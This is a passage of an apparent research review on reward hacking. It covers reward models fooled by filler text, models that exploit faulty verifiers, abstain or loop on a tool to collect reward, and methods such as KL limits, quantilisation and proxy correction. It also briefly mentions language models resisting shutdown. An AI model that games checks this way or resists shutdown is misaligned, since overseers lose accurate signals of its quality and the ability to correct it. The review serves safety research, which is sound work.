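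In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) searched directly for such strings. They looked for text that, when added to flawed mathematical solutions, would raise the scores given by reward models that grade each step. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 100 added fragments raised the average score from 0.24 to 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. The same text raised the score of flawed solutions to new problems from 0.31 to 0.92. It consisted largely of formatting marks and connecting words such as "Therefore". The search worked much less well on a larger version of the model, where the best average score was 0.35, and failed altogether on a third model. So wrong answers can get near-perfect scores from some reward models, but such answers are not equally easy to find for every model.

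### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions. The proxy was a formula, not a learned reward model, and it rewarded citations, legal jargon and length regardless of whether the answer was right. After training, accuracy on 320 test questions had fallen from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of questions the model answered in the required form had fallen from 90.0% to 10.9%.

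The study calls this strategic abstention and offers a proof that never answering is optimal under such a proxy. The proof assumes that adding an answer does not change the citations, jargon or length. But then a text scores the same with or without an answer, and Boltzmann weighting would leave the relative probabilities of the two versions unchanged, so something other than the score must have favoured the version without an answer.

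The likely cause is the length limit. The model could write at most 256 text fragments and was told to put the answer at the end. The proxy kept rewarding length up to about 308 words, more than would fit. By the end of training, responses filled the entire space and left no room for the answer. The answer was a neglected feature, since it used up a limited resource and the proxy gave it no weight. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge they cannot tell whether the model learned to avoid answering or simply ran out of room. A test with a higher limit would settle this. They also trained only one model with one random seed.

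How bad the result is depends on how true utility is measured. Sahoo and Shenk also define a score of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. The average on this score fell only from 0.10 to about 0.03, because the model also gave far fewer wrong answers. Confident wrong advice from a lawyer, for example, can be worse than no advice.

Their figures also show why published divergences need careful interpretation. Between training steps 15 and 45, accuracy on a smaller set of 84 questions fell by 17 percentage points, but the logged KL divergence was only 0.007 nats at the end. If that were the divergence over whole answers, accuracy could differ from its starting value by at most 6 points. Sampling error may explain part of the discrepancy, but the logged number is probably an average per token.

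### Other collapses in 2026

*Learning to Present* (2026) trained an agent to make slides using tools for research, writing and checking. The reward included a bonus of 0.01 for each successful step, and the tool for reviewing the slides always reported success. After 1,000 training steps, the agent used that tool on all 35 of its turns, produced no slides and got a quality score of zero. Training had no KL penalty, and the reward rose from about −1 towards 0 as the agent settled into this behaviour. The agent thus concentrated on one behaviour at the bottom of the quality scale, though that behaviour may not have earned the highest available reward.

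Tiwari and colleagues also trained a small language model on competition mathematics, using only the reward models' scores. The scores rose above 0.9, but accuracy stayed below 4%. With one reward model, the language model learned to write elaborate but flawed solutions. With another, it avoided mistakes by writing very little. Accuracy was low throughout, so training mostly failed to improve it rather than making it worse. Tiwari and colleagues attribute about 43% of the gain in reward to style.

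*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a result closer to the worst point. An automatic checker accepted or rejected each answer, and it accepted some wrong ones. In the main experiment, 56% of the model's answers exploited the checker before reinforcement learning began. By the end of training, almost 98% did, and 2.2% were correct. The pattern was the same across all five random seeds. Because the bad answers were so common at the start, moving all the probability onto them could take as little as 0.6 nats.

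A coding model in *What Broke & Why* (2026) collapsed for a different reason. It was trained to fix bugs in large software projects and was rewarded only when a fix worked. It almost never succeeded, so in nearly every group of attempts, every reward was zero and training had nothing to learn from. Within half an hour, the model was writing only four text fragments instead of code. Ideal weighting would have made the rare successes more likely. The collapse came from the training method and the difficulty of the task, so it is not evidence that the proxy's optimum was bad.

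### How far quality falls

Two other studies measured quality throughout training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) used reward models that write out a judgement, and compared their ratings with those of a separate gold judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) used lists of grading criteria as the proxy, and tested the trained models on medical and scientific questions that differed from the training questions. The table lists their results alongside the collapses that had a clear measure of correctness.

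| Study | Proxy score | Independent measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* | Rating rose from 1,808 to 1,972 | Rating fell from a peak of 803 to 502 |
| *Rubric Dropout*, medicine | Rose to 72% | Fell from a peak of 31% to about 28% |
| *Rubric Dropout*, science | Kept rising | Fell 22 points from a peak of about 67% |
| *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, main experiment | Acceptance rose from 69.5% to 99.4% | Correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2% |
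| *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, second starting model | Acceptance rose from 80.5% to 98.8% | Correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5% |
| Sahoo and Shenk | Rose from about −0.5 to 1.7 | Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2% |

When a system is optimised against a learned reward model or grading criteria, quality usually declines only partly. The size of the decline varies a great deal, and some measurements are noisy. In the study of generative reward models, one comparison model's gold rating rose by 128 points in ten training steps. Quality may also stay the same while the proxy improves. In a case reported in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, rewriting an AI system's instructions raised its pass rate on one criterion from 23% to 80% because the system adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but it was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

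Results near the minimum come mostly from narrow proxies that an easy bad answer can satisfy. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) also conclude in their survey of the field, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, that total failure at the task is rare and that models more often learn to look good to the evaluator. But these studies can't be used to estimate how often each pattern occurs, because researchers often choose a setting in order to show a failure.

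The experiments of Gao and colleagues also covered a limited range of optimisation. Ten nats can move all the probability to a group of answers only if the group starts with a probability of at least 1 in 22,000. Rarer failures could go undetected in these experiments and still dominate under stronger optimisation.

A synthetic gold reward also cannot reveal where the gold model's scores differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, without actually doing so. An evaluator fooled in the same way would have recorded a success. The gold and proxy models may also share errors, since both are neural networks trained on similar text. If both overrate a certain kind of answer, optimisation can make it common while gold reward keeps rising. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes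 a reward model that had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Comparing it with a gold model that also overrated apologies would not have revealed the error.

Gold reward also becomes less reliable as answers become stranger, because the gold model was itself trained on ordinary ones. A standardised gold score has no obvious minimum. An accuracy of 2% is close to the lowest possible, but a gold reward one standard deviation below its peak may still be far above the worst answer's reward.

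Human ratings avoid some of these problems. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses several people's ratings of the same answers to predict how much Boltzmann weighting by a proxy will improve the ratings. The method applies to small KL divergences, where quality is usually still rising, so it does not measure how people would judge the answers under much stronger optimisation.

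## Ways to keep probability off a bad optimum

Developers can limit how far optimisation moves probability, or correct the proxy where its errors would matter most, even though few can check how it ranks the rarest outcomes.

### Limits on KL divergence

If true utility is always between 0 and 1 and optimisation moves the distribution D nats away from the reference distribution, mean true utility falls by at most √(D/2). Pinsker's inequality limits the total probability moved to √(D/2), and moving probability from one outcome to another lowers the mean by at most the amount moved, because no two utilities differ by more than 1.

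This guarantee holds for any proxy, even one that ranks every outcome backwards, but it weakens quickly. The largest possible loss is 0.1 at 0.02 nats and 0.5 at 0.5 nats. At 2 nats the bound reaches 1 and no longer rules out any loss. Reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarisation typically reaches about 10 nats before quality starts to fall, so keeping the guaranteed loss below 0.1 would mean giving up most of the usual improvement.

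For rare outcomes, a KL limit protects better than the general bound suggests. If an outcome has a reference probability of one in a million, 2 nats can raise it to about 18% at most, and 0.1 nats to about 1.2%. (With heavy-tailed scores the limit still caps the loss of true utility, though the proxy score can rise without limit.)

Developers usually set a penalty per nat instead of a fixed limit, and the covariance identity gives a bound for that case. If the proxy and true utility are both between 0 and 1, neither has a standard deviation above 1/2, so their covariance is at least −1/4. Raising the pressure from zero to β therefore lowers mean true utility by at most β/4.

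Both bounds measure the loss from a fixed reference distribution, but some training methods periodically replace the reference model with the current one. Under exact Boltzmann weighting, k rounds at pressure β are equivalent to one round at kβ, because each round multiplies every probability by exp(βM). *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares such resets with single-stage training. Proxy reward ended up in roughly the same range, as the calculation predicts, but true reward was significantly higher with the resets. The paper attributes the difference to the training path, since the ideal weighting cannot explain it.

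### Goldilocks' law

Marklund and colleagues prove that limited optimisation pressure can be better than none, even when the proxy gives very little information about true utility. Their agent's baseline is a random choice among the policies that achieve contemporary value, the best anyone can expect without information. The agent maximises λ times its expected proxy score, minus the KL divergence from this baseline, where λ is the optimisation pressure.

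If there is some chance that these starting policies differ in true value, the theorem guarantees that, for any positive number of bits K, some proxy with at most K bits of information about true utility and some positive λ together give an expected true utility above contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law.

One construction shows why so little information is enough. Suppose the designer sends the true utility function (rounded, if necessary) with a small probability p, and a constant otherwise. A constant proxy leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged, and the true utility function improves it, so expected utility rises. Lowering p can make the proxy's average information as small as we like, but also lowers the expected gain in proportion.

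Goldilocks' law concerns a proxy and a pressure chosen together. It does not imply that every proxy has a good pressure, and the negative of true utility clearly has none. It also gives no method for finding λ, which requires some information about true utility, such as the bound on the angle that Karwowski and colleagues need for early stopping.

### Quantilisation

Jessica Taylor proposed a different restraint, quantilisation, in 2016. A quantiliser ranks outcomes by proxy score, keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution, and draws an outcome from that fraction at random. If the cut-off falls within a group of tied outcomes, the definition in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) divides the remaining probability among them in proportion to their reference probabilities.

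No outcome becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if harm is never negative, expected harm grows by at most a factor of 1/q, whatever errors the proxy contains. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to taking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, which is very likely safe even though nobody has checked any particular apple.

The three-outcome example shows how the choice of q matters. Outcome A is common and has a true utility of 0, B has a true utility of 1, and C is rare and has the highest proxy score but a true utility of −1.

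| q | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Mean proxy score | Mean true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.38 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.025 | 1.03 | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0.00 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Boltzmann weighting reaches a mean true utility of only 0.61 at its best pressure. Because the gaps in score are equal, raising the odds of B over A by some factor also raises the odds of C over B by the same factor. Quantilisation at q = 0.4 instead removes A and multiplies the probabilities of B and C both by 2.5.

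The best q is never worse than the best β, for any proxy and any true utility. Boltzmann weighting multiplies probabilities by a factor that rises with the score, and any such weighting is a mixture of quantilisers. Its expected utility is therefore a weighted average of theirs, which cannot exceed that of the best one. In the example, weighting at β = 1.5 is equivalent to using q = 1 with probability 39%, q = 0.4 with probability 55%, and q = 0.01 with probability 6%. Their utilities are 0.38, 0.95 and −1, which average 0.61 when weighted by those probabilities.

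In the example, quantilisation beats the best Boltzmann weighting when q is between about 0.05 and 0.63, and does worse outside that range. Boltzmann weighting can also do better if the proxy is accurate and both methods use the same KL divergence. If C's true utility were 2, matching its score, then at a divergence of 0.92 nats, quantilisation with q = 0.4 would give a mean of 1.03 and Boltzmann weighting would give 1.14.

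Choosing q is therefore the main difficulty. Demski and Garrabrant warn that adjusting the risk level can seem to keep improving performance until the system fails, possibly suddenly. In the table, the mean proxy score rises at every step while true utility falls from 0.95 to −1. Everitt and colleagues define a quantilising agent that needs someone to supply its threshold, and they leave open the question of when an agent could adapt the threshold as it interacts with its environment.

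The guarantee also depends on a safe reference distribution, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where such distributions would come from. A quantilising agent would also have no special reason to keep quantilising when it modified itself or built other agents. Repetition weakens the guarantee too. If an agent makes 20 choices in a row with q = 0.5 each time, a particular harmful sequence can become 2^20 (about a million) times as likely as under the reference distribution.

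### Chi-squared penalties

Another restraint replaces KL divergence with a measure that grows much faster when rare outcomes become common. Let w(x) = P(x)/π0(x) be the factor by which optimisation multiplies the probability of outcome x. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = Σ π0(x) (w(x) − 1)².

Raising an outcome from one in a million to 1% costs only 0.08 nats of KL divergence, but it adds about 100 to χ².

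The chi-squared divergence leads to a lower bound on true utility. Let m and g be the proxy and true utility, each shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference distribution. Let r be their correlation, which must be positive. The part of the proxy that true utility does not account for is e = m − rg. Under the reference distribution, e has mean 0 and variance 1 − 2r² + r² = 1 − r².

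After optimisation, the mean of e is Σ π0(x) (w(x) − 1) e(x). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality states that the average product of two quantities is at most the square root of the product of their mean squares. Here the two quantities are w − 1, with mean square χ², and e, with mean square 1 − r². So

E_P[e] ≤ √((1 − r²) χ²).

Since m = rg + e, rearranging gives

E_P[g] ≥ (1/r) × (E_P[m] − √((1 − r²) χ²)).

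Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) prove this bound for policies in *Correlated Proxies*. They recommend maximising the mean proxy score minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). If the right-hand side of the bound is positive, true utility has certainly improved.

The bound is informative in the three-outcome example, where r is 0.83. For Boltzmann weighting at β = 1.5, it guarantees a gain of at least 0.19 in mean true utility, and the actual gain is 0.23. At β = 3, it allows a loss of 0.08, almost exactly the actual loss. The distribution that maximises the bound puts 93% of the probability on B and 7% on C. Its mean true utility is 0.86, with a guaranteed minimum of 0.72.

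This works better than a KL penalty because, above a cut-off, an outcome's weight rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially. But if the penalty shrinks to zero, all the probability still moves to C.

The method's weakness is that it relies on an estimate of the correlation r. A sample of 50 outcomes may well miss C. In a sample with only A and B, the proxy matches true utility perfectly, so r appears to be 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. The method would then give C all the probability.

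The bound can also be too cautious. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases, for every correlation between 0 and 1, in which some policy improves both the proxy and true utility but no policy makes the bound positive. Maximising the bound is then safe but may not improve true utility.

### Penalising actions or their consequences

When an agent acts repeatedly, the effect of a penalty depends on which distribution it applies to. The usual KL penalty compares the actions two policies would choose in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare how often each policy reaches each situation and takes each action there. They prove that almost no penalty on action choices alone can guarantee an improvement.

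In one experiment, an agent gives insulin to simulated patients with diabetes, and its proxy puts too much weight on saving money. Giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the distribution of actions, but over time it moves the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range.

They tested the penalties in five settings, including a traffic simulator whose proxy was average speed. Without a penalty, the simulated self-driving cars blocked the slip roads so that cars already on the motorway could go faster. In the language-model setting, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for true utility. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, where higher (or less negative) is better.

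| Setting | Reference policy | No penalty | KL, actions only | KL, situations and actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
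| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | Same as actions only | 16.94 |

Optimising the proxy without a penalty did much worse than the reference policy in every setting. In the insulin and tomato settings, comparing situations as well as actions helped a lot. The evidence that chi-squared works better than KL is weaker. For the language model, the difference of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between runs. In pandemic control, a KL penalty on situations alone did best, at −10.24.

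Laidlaw and colleagues reported each penalty at the strength that gave the highest true reward. Someone who cannot measure true reward might choose a worse strength, although the chi-squared penalty also worked over a wider range of strengths. The chi-squared penalty is harder to apply because nobody can calculate the frequencies of situations exactly, so they estimated them with a second neural network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

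### Correcting the proxy before optimising it

Limiting optimisation does not correct the proxy's errors. Developers can also pay experts to judge some outcomes, then use those judgements to revise the proxy. They usually sample these outcomes from the untuned model, but such a sample rarely includes the outcomes that optimisation will make common.

Dandapanthula and colleagues propose envelope sampling as a better choice. Suppose the developers draw the outcomes to be judged from a distribution ρ, revise the proxy, and then apply Boltzmann weighting. The loss compared with optimising true utility, again counting 1/β per nat of divergence, is at most

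(β/2) × c × Var_ρ(error),

where the error is the difference between true utility and the revised proxy. The coverage factor c is the largest ratio of an outcome's probability after optimisation to its probability under ρ, at any point as the revised proxy gradually changes into true utility. The earlier version of this bound, with the reference distribution in place of ρ, is a special case.

To keep c small, ρ must give enough probability to every outcome that optimisation might favour. Envelope sampling starts with a class of plausible reward functions. For each outcome, it takes the highest probability that optimising any of these functions would produce, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. The resulting distribution has the smallest possible worst-case c.

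The earlier model with rare, overrated answers shows the advantage. Suppose one bad answer has a reference probability of 0.001, and the proxy scores it 1 above the good answer. At β = 10, optimising the proxy would give the bad answer 96% of the probability, while optimising true utility would give the good answer nearly 100%. If the plausible rewards are those between the proxy and true utility, the highest probability is 0.96 for the bad answer and about 1 for the good one, so the envelope puts 49% on the bad answer and 51% on the good one. Its coverage factor is 1.96, compared with 957 for the reference distribution.

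Developers do not know true utility in practice, so Dandapanthula and colleagues use the class of all reward functions within a certain distance of the current proxy. They say developers typically cannot verify whether true utility is within that distance. The envelope for this class depends only on the probabilities of a model already optimised against the current proxy. One can sample from that model and keep rare answers more often than common ones. This requires an extra round of training and discards many samples.

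They also calculate how many judgements are needed when K bad answers are equally overrated and a revision corrects only the answers that were judged. Suppose there are 1,000 bad answers with a combined reference probability of 0.001, and the developers want 95% confidence of finding them all. About 20,000 draws from the envelope are enough. After 1.8 million draws from the reference distribution, about a dozen or more bad answers would probably remain, and strong enough optimisation would put nearly all the probability on them. No method can be reliable with fewer than about 1,900 judgements. Real revisions often generalise from one answer to others, so far fewer judgements could be needed in practice.

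The experiment with trivia questions matched this model closely. The error rate was 37.7% with the original proxy. After 256 judgements, it was still above 33% when the judged answers came from the untuned model, but 2.1% when they came from the envelope, which is lower than before optimisation. Drawing every answer at least once took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the untuned model.

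For the experiment with clinical notes, the table adds the results of envelope sampling to the earlier ones.

| Source of the eight notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Untuned model | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Envelope | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The two trained models differed in quality by 0.095, with a 95% interval of 0.049 to 0.150. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but quality was only 0.007 higher than with no training. An AI model judged the quality because the researchers could not have doctors review thousands of notes.

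A more familiar method is to collect new human judgements of the trained model's answers, retrain the proxy and repeat, but each round requires more judgements and another training run. Dandapanthula and colleagues also found that sampling directly from the optimised model was not enough when the proxy overrated different bad answers by different amounts, presumably because the most overrated ones dominated the samples.

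### Tempering the reference model

Boltzmann weighting can also start from a sharper reference distribution. Wang and colleagues raise each reference probability to a power α before applying the usual weighting, so the probability of x is proportional to π0(x)^α exp(βM(x)). This is called tempering, and an α above 1 makes rare outcomes even rarer.

In the three-outcome example, B is 39 times as likely as C under the reference distribution. Setting α = 2 squares this ratio to 1,521. The pressure at which C overtakes B doubles from 3.66 to 7.33, and the highest mean true utility rises from 0.61 to 0.90. Tempering only delays the collapse, because C still has the highest score. It also suppresses good outcomes that are rare, and a very large α selects the most common outcome, which in the example is A, worth 0.

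Wang and colleagues choose α and β using a small set of questions with known answers. In one experiment, a model answered multiple-choice science questions with images, and an artificial proxy favoured the correct answer in a fixed share of cases. The model was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answer, and 66.1% when it always chose its most likely one. Someone who always chose the answer the proxy favoured would be right only as often as the proxy was.

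With 200 questions to set α and β, the combination generally did at least as well as either the model or the proxy alone. As the proxy got worse, the combination's accuracy fell gradually to the model's, because the best β shrank towards zero. When the proxy's accuracy was below about 40%, roughly that of guessing, a negative β did better still, because the answer the proxy scored highest was usually wrong. This protection depends on having correct answers for the 200 questions, and on those questions being similar to later ones.

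### Combining several proxies

Combining several proxies can help if they have different errors. Suppose a second proxy in the three-outcome example gives A and B the same scores as the first but gives C a score of 0. Averaging the two proxies gives B and C equal scores, so in the limit B has 97.5% of the probability and mean true utility is 0.95. Using the lower of the two scores for each outcome makes B the only optimum. If the second proxy also scores C too high, neither method helps.

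Wang and colleagues calculate how much shared errors limit the benefit of combining proxies. In their model, each proxy scores a correct answer and a wrong one. The correct answer's score minus the wrong one's is normally distributed with a positive mean. If the mean and standard deviation are both 1, one proxy is right 84% of the time, and the sum of ten proxies with independent errors is right 99.9% of the time. If every pair of errors instead has a correlation of 0.5, ten proxies are right 91% of the time, and adding more cannot raise this above about 92%.

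They also tested an ensemble of four language models on school mathematics problems. One model wrote up to 200 answers to each problem, and each of the four scored every answer by how likely it was to write that answer itself. The researchers set the weights on these scores using 200 problems and tested them on another 1,119. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model writing the answers | One answer, no selection | Equal weights | Best-of-n, best proxy | Calibrated weights |
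|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 43.7 | 55.5 | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 | 44.1 | 56.0 | 63.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 | 63.6 | 71.6 | 75.5 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

Calibrated weights beat the best simple proxy by 1.4 to 3.4 points for the three weaker models but did not help the strongest one. Much of the gain probably comes from relying on a better judge. When Gemma-3 wrote the answers, the calibrated weight was 33.9 on Phi-3.5 and almost zero on Gemma-3. The results therefore give little evidence about whether ensembles prevent severe over-optimisation, particularly when all the proxies share an error.

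Neth points out that even a set of proxies can leave out something important if nobody can measure it. If more proxies are added but they also omit that feature, an optimiser could still push it to its lower bound.

### Changing the proxy over time

The theorems about neglected features assume a fixed proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing the proxy at regular intervals can avoid the loss. At each stage, they calculate how much true utility each feature would add per unit of extra cost. The next proxy includes the features with the highest and lowest ratios, and the optimiser must hold all the others constant. It therefore gives up some of the feature with the lowest ratio to gain more of the one with the highest. Under the Compactness condition, repeating this leads to the best feasible outcome.

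The recommendation example shows how this works. Revenue and quality start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and the squares of all four can add up to at most 100. Let each proxy be the sum of its two features:

| Stage | Features in the proxy | New value of each | Total true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | None | 16.0 |
| 1 | Revenue and diversity | 5.48 | 18.95 |
| 2 | Quality and well-being | 4.47 | 19.90 |
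| 3 | Revenue and quality | 5 | 19.95 |
| 4 | Diversity and well-being | 5 | 20.0 |

The total reaches its maximum of 20, whereas optimising revenue and quality throughout would have ended at 14.1.

Neth objects that this scheme needs the measurements the proxy was meant to replace. Any feature may have to enter the proxy at some stage, so people must be able to measure every feature and know how much each one adds to true utility. Holding the other features constant is also difficult if nobody can measure them.

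Neth's own proposal requires much less. People optimise the best proxy they have, stop if things seem to be getting worse, then look for a better proxy and start again. They need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, not its level or what causes the change. This stops a decline from continuing, but it does not guarantee the best outcome, or even an improvement, because true utility could fall from the first step.

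How much it limits the damage depends on how quickly people notice. In the three-outcome example, mean true utility falls from 0.61 to 0.30 as β rises from 1.5 to 3. If people judged about 55 outcomes at each of these two values, the fall would be twice its standard error. Smaller declines would take more judgements to detect, and some harm may be irreversible by the time anyone notices it.

People must also be able to stop optimising the proxy. Neth considers the proposal plausible for public policy, though laws or institutions may keep a failing target in place. For AI, the proposal requires a system that lets people switch it off. Neth notes some evidence that current language models resist shutdown, but it is unclear how much of this is role-play.

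Marklund and colleagues also recommend updating the proxy while the agent acts. Their lower bound on the information a safe proxy needs applies to a proxy fixed before anyone knows which outcomes the agent can bring about. With continual updates, the agent could ask about the outcomes it is considering, so the designer would not have to anticipate all the others. They leave open when this would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.
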